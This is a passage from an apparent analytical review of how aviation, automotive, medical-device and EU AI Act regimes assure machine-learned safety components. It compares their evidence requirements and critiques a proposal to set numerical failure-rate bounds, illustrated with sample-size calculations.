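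In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules for AI. They cover Levels 1 and 2 and data-driven methods, including supervised and unsupervised learning (Aviacionaldia, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). The proposal contains general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, which a second proposal will adapt to particular areas of aviation. Comments closed in March 2026. As of September, EASA had not published its responses (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). Developers expect regulators to accept ED-324 as one way to comply with the future rules.

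EASA also publishes technical guidance in a series of concept papers. The second issue appeared in 2024, and EASA released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and concepts) and Level 3 systems. It therefore covers systems that neither NPA 2025-07 nor the first issue of ED-324 covers.

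In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) says applicants should show how they selected and labelled their data, whether the data represent the declared operational domain, and how the model's performance relates to the aircraft's safety assessment. They also need a plan for detecting changes in the data after deployment. The amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system.

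The paper applies the same principle to AI tools. A tool may not need qualification if an airline or manufacturer fully and independently checks its output, but it must be qualified if people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check. An AI program that labels training images would therefore need qualification unless people checked its labels, and the errors in KITTI show that such checks can miss a great deal.

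### Medical devices and planned changes

The FDA assesses AI in medical devices case by case. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, keep test data separate from training data, report performance for relevant patient groups, and plan for monitoring after release. A description of how the manufacturer chose the test cases would have been especially useful for the Hypotension Prediction Index, because its original test left out many stable patients with moderately low blood pressure.

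A significant change to an FDA-approved medical device normally requires a new submission. Under guidance the FDA finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their effects on benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

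For example, a company could plan to retrain a blood-pressure alarm on data from more hospitals and release the new version only if, on a fixed test set, it detects at least as many episodes as the old version without raising more false alarms. Such a plan makes it practical to correct a model as patients and equipment change. It also makes safety depend heavily on the plan's tests, which must reveal any new errors that retraining introduces. Reusing one fixed test set weakens those tests, because developers may gradually tune the model to it.

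### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs a third-party assessment under certain EU laws. The provider must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and make the system appropriately accurate and robust.

How these duties apply depends on the type of product. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they apply directly to medical devices that need an outside assessment. For cars, aircraft and trains, the Act obliges EU lawmakers to take its requirements into account when they write future rules for those sectors. Article 108 does this for aviation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. A carmaker will therefore encounter most of the requirements through vehicle approval rules rather than a separate AI assessment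 of its pedestrian detector.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk duties to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The duties did not yet bind these products at the end of 2026, but manufacturers with long development cycles cannot wait until the duties apply, because they are already collecting the data for models that will be on sale in 2028.

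### The regimes compared

| Regime | Permitted criticality | Main evidence | Numerical targets | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 with TR 5469 | Functions up to SIL 4, but no requirements specific to learned models | Controlled process, traceability and tests | For dangerous failures of the function, not for software alone | Analyse the effects and repeat affected checks |
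| ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Up to ASIL D | Safety case linking hazards, requirements, data and tests | For random hardware failures; the manufacturer sets others | Approve a modified AI system again before release |
| UL 4600 | No upper limit | Safety case and independent assessment | Chosen and justified by the manufacturer | Update the safety case |
| Draft ED-324 | Up to DAL C | Assurance of requirements, data, model and implementation | Performance thresholds from system requirements | No learning in service; a new version must qualify |
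| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI Levels 1 and 2 | AI assurance, human factors and ethics | Through the aircraft's safety assessment | Control versions and monitor performance |
| FDA guidance | No general upper limit | Tests on separate data, with results for patient groups | Set for each device | New submission, or a plan agreed in advance |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses permitted with conditions | Risk management, data checks and technical documentation | None; the provider declares the accuracy | New assessment after a substantial change, unless planned in advance |

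The standards differ more in how critical a function they allow a learned component to perform than in the kinds of evidence they require. The first issue of ED-324 can be used for aircraft systems only up to DAL C, while a carmaker may use a learned detector in a function rated ASIL D if the safety case is good enough. This is partly because a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can often stop when its perception fails. But the automotive approach also relies more on the judgement of the people who write and assess the safety case.

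### Who sets the accepted error rate?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, criticise AI regulation for demanding safety without stating how often a system may fail or how to measure its failure rate. They are right about the AI Act, which requires "appropriate" accuracy and an acceptable remaining risk but gives no figure for either. A manufacturer could complete all the required documents and still not know whether missing one pedestrian in 1,000 is acceptable.

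The proposal has two stages. First, an authority publicly fixes an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which it applies. Then an assessor tests the system on sampled inputs and calculates an upper bound on its failure probability. The test changes each image slightly at random, for example by adding glare, scratches or noise, and estimates how often such changes would cause a wrong answer. The test does not need access to the network's weights.

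The first stage would force a decision that current rules leave open. The second has serious problems in the paper's own example, an emergency braking system that may fail at most once in a billion hours. The paper reports no measurements for this example. The method starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so it leaves out any person whom the detector misses even in an unaltered image. It also estimates a probability per altered image, while the target is per hour.

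Even if the target were one failure in a billion images, the required test would be impossible. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average can lie from its true value. For 99 per cent confidence and a margin of 10⁻⁹, it requires

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

A camera recording 30 images a second would take more than two billion years to record enough images. The simpler rule for tests without a failure still requires 4.6 billion independent images.

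Levy and Perl take their limit from aviation, where it does not apply to software alone. Pai explains that aviation's software guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities. The numerical objective applies to an aircraft function. Engineers allocate shares of it to hardware, while the DAL determines how rigorously they develop the software. The same combination of a public numerical objective for the system and process requirements for the code could work for a learned component.

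Pai derives the sign-warning system's permitted miss rate of 10 per cent per image from a public limit of this kind. Pai also calculates that a team needs 26,393 independent test images to estimate the miss rate within 1.2 percentage points, with a one-in-1,000 chance of a larger error. A development team could collect that many images.

The accepted error rate depends on the system's purpose and design, and it can be surprisingly high. A second sensor or an attentive pilot raises the accepted rate further. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites a similar principle from Bloomfield and Rushby, that when engineers can give only weak assurance for a component, the architecture should compensate, for example with a strongly assured guard that checks the component's output.

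However, those independent images cannot show whether misses cluster within a single approach to a sign. A regulator who accepts a system-level argument must therefore check both the rates and the link between them.

The hands-free driving example has the same gap. Abbaspour and colleagues give an illustrative limit of one undesired event in a million kilometres, and they would tighten the component's requirements if tests showed a higher risk. They permit the component one wrong classification in ten hours, which at 100 kilometres an hour is one in 1,000 kilometres. This rate meets the limit only if at most one wrong classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. That may be true, since most drivers would notice that they had left the motorway, but the proportion has to be measured.

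In aviation, at least the starting number for the calculation is public. Under ISO 21448, the manufacturer chooses the acceptance criterion and need not publish it, so two carmakers could comply while accepting very different risks to pedestrians. Levy and Perl's criticism is strongest here. A regulator could fix this by publishing a tolerable rate of collisions that automatic braking should have prevented and letting each manufacturer work out what its camera, network and second channel must achieve.
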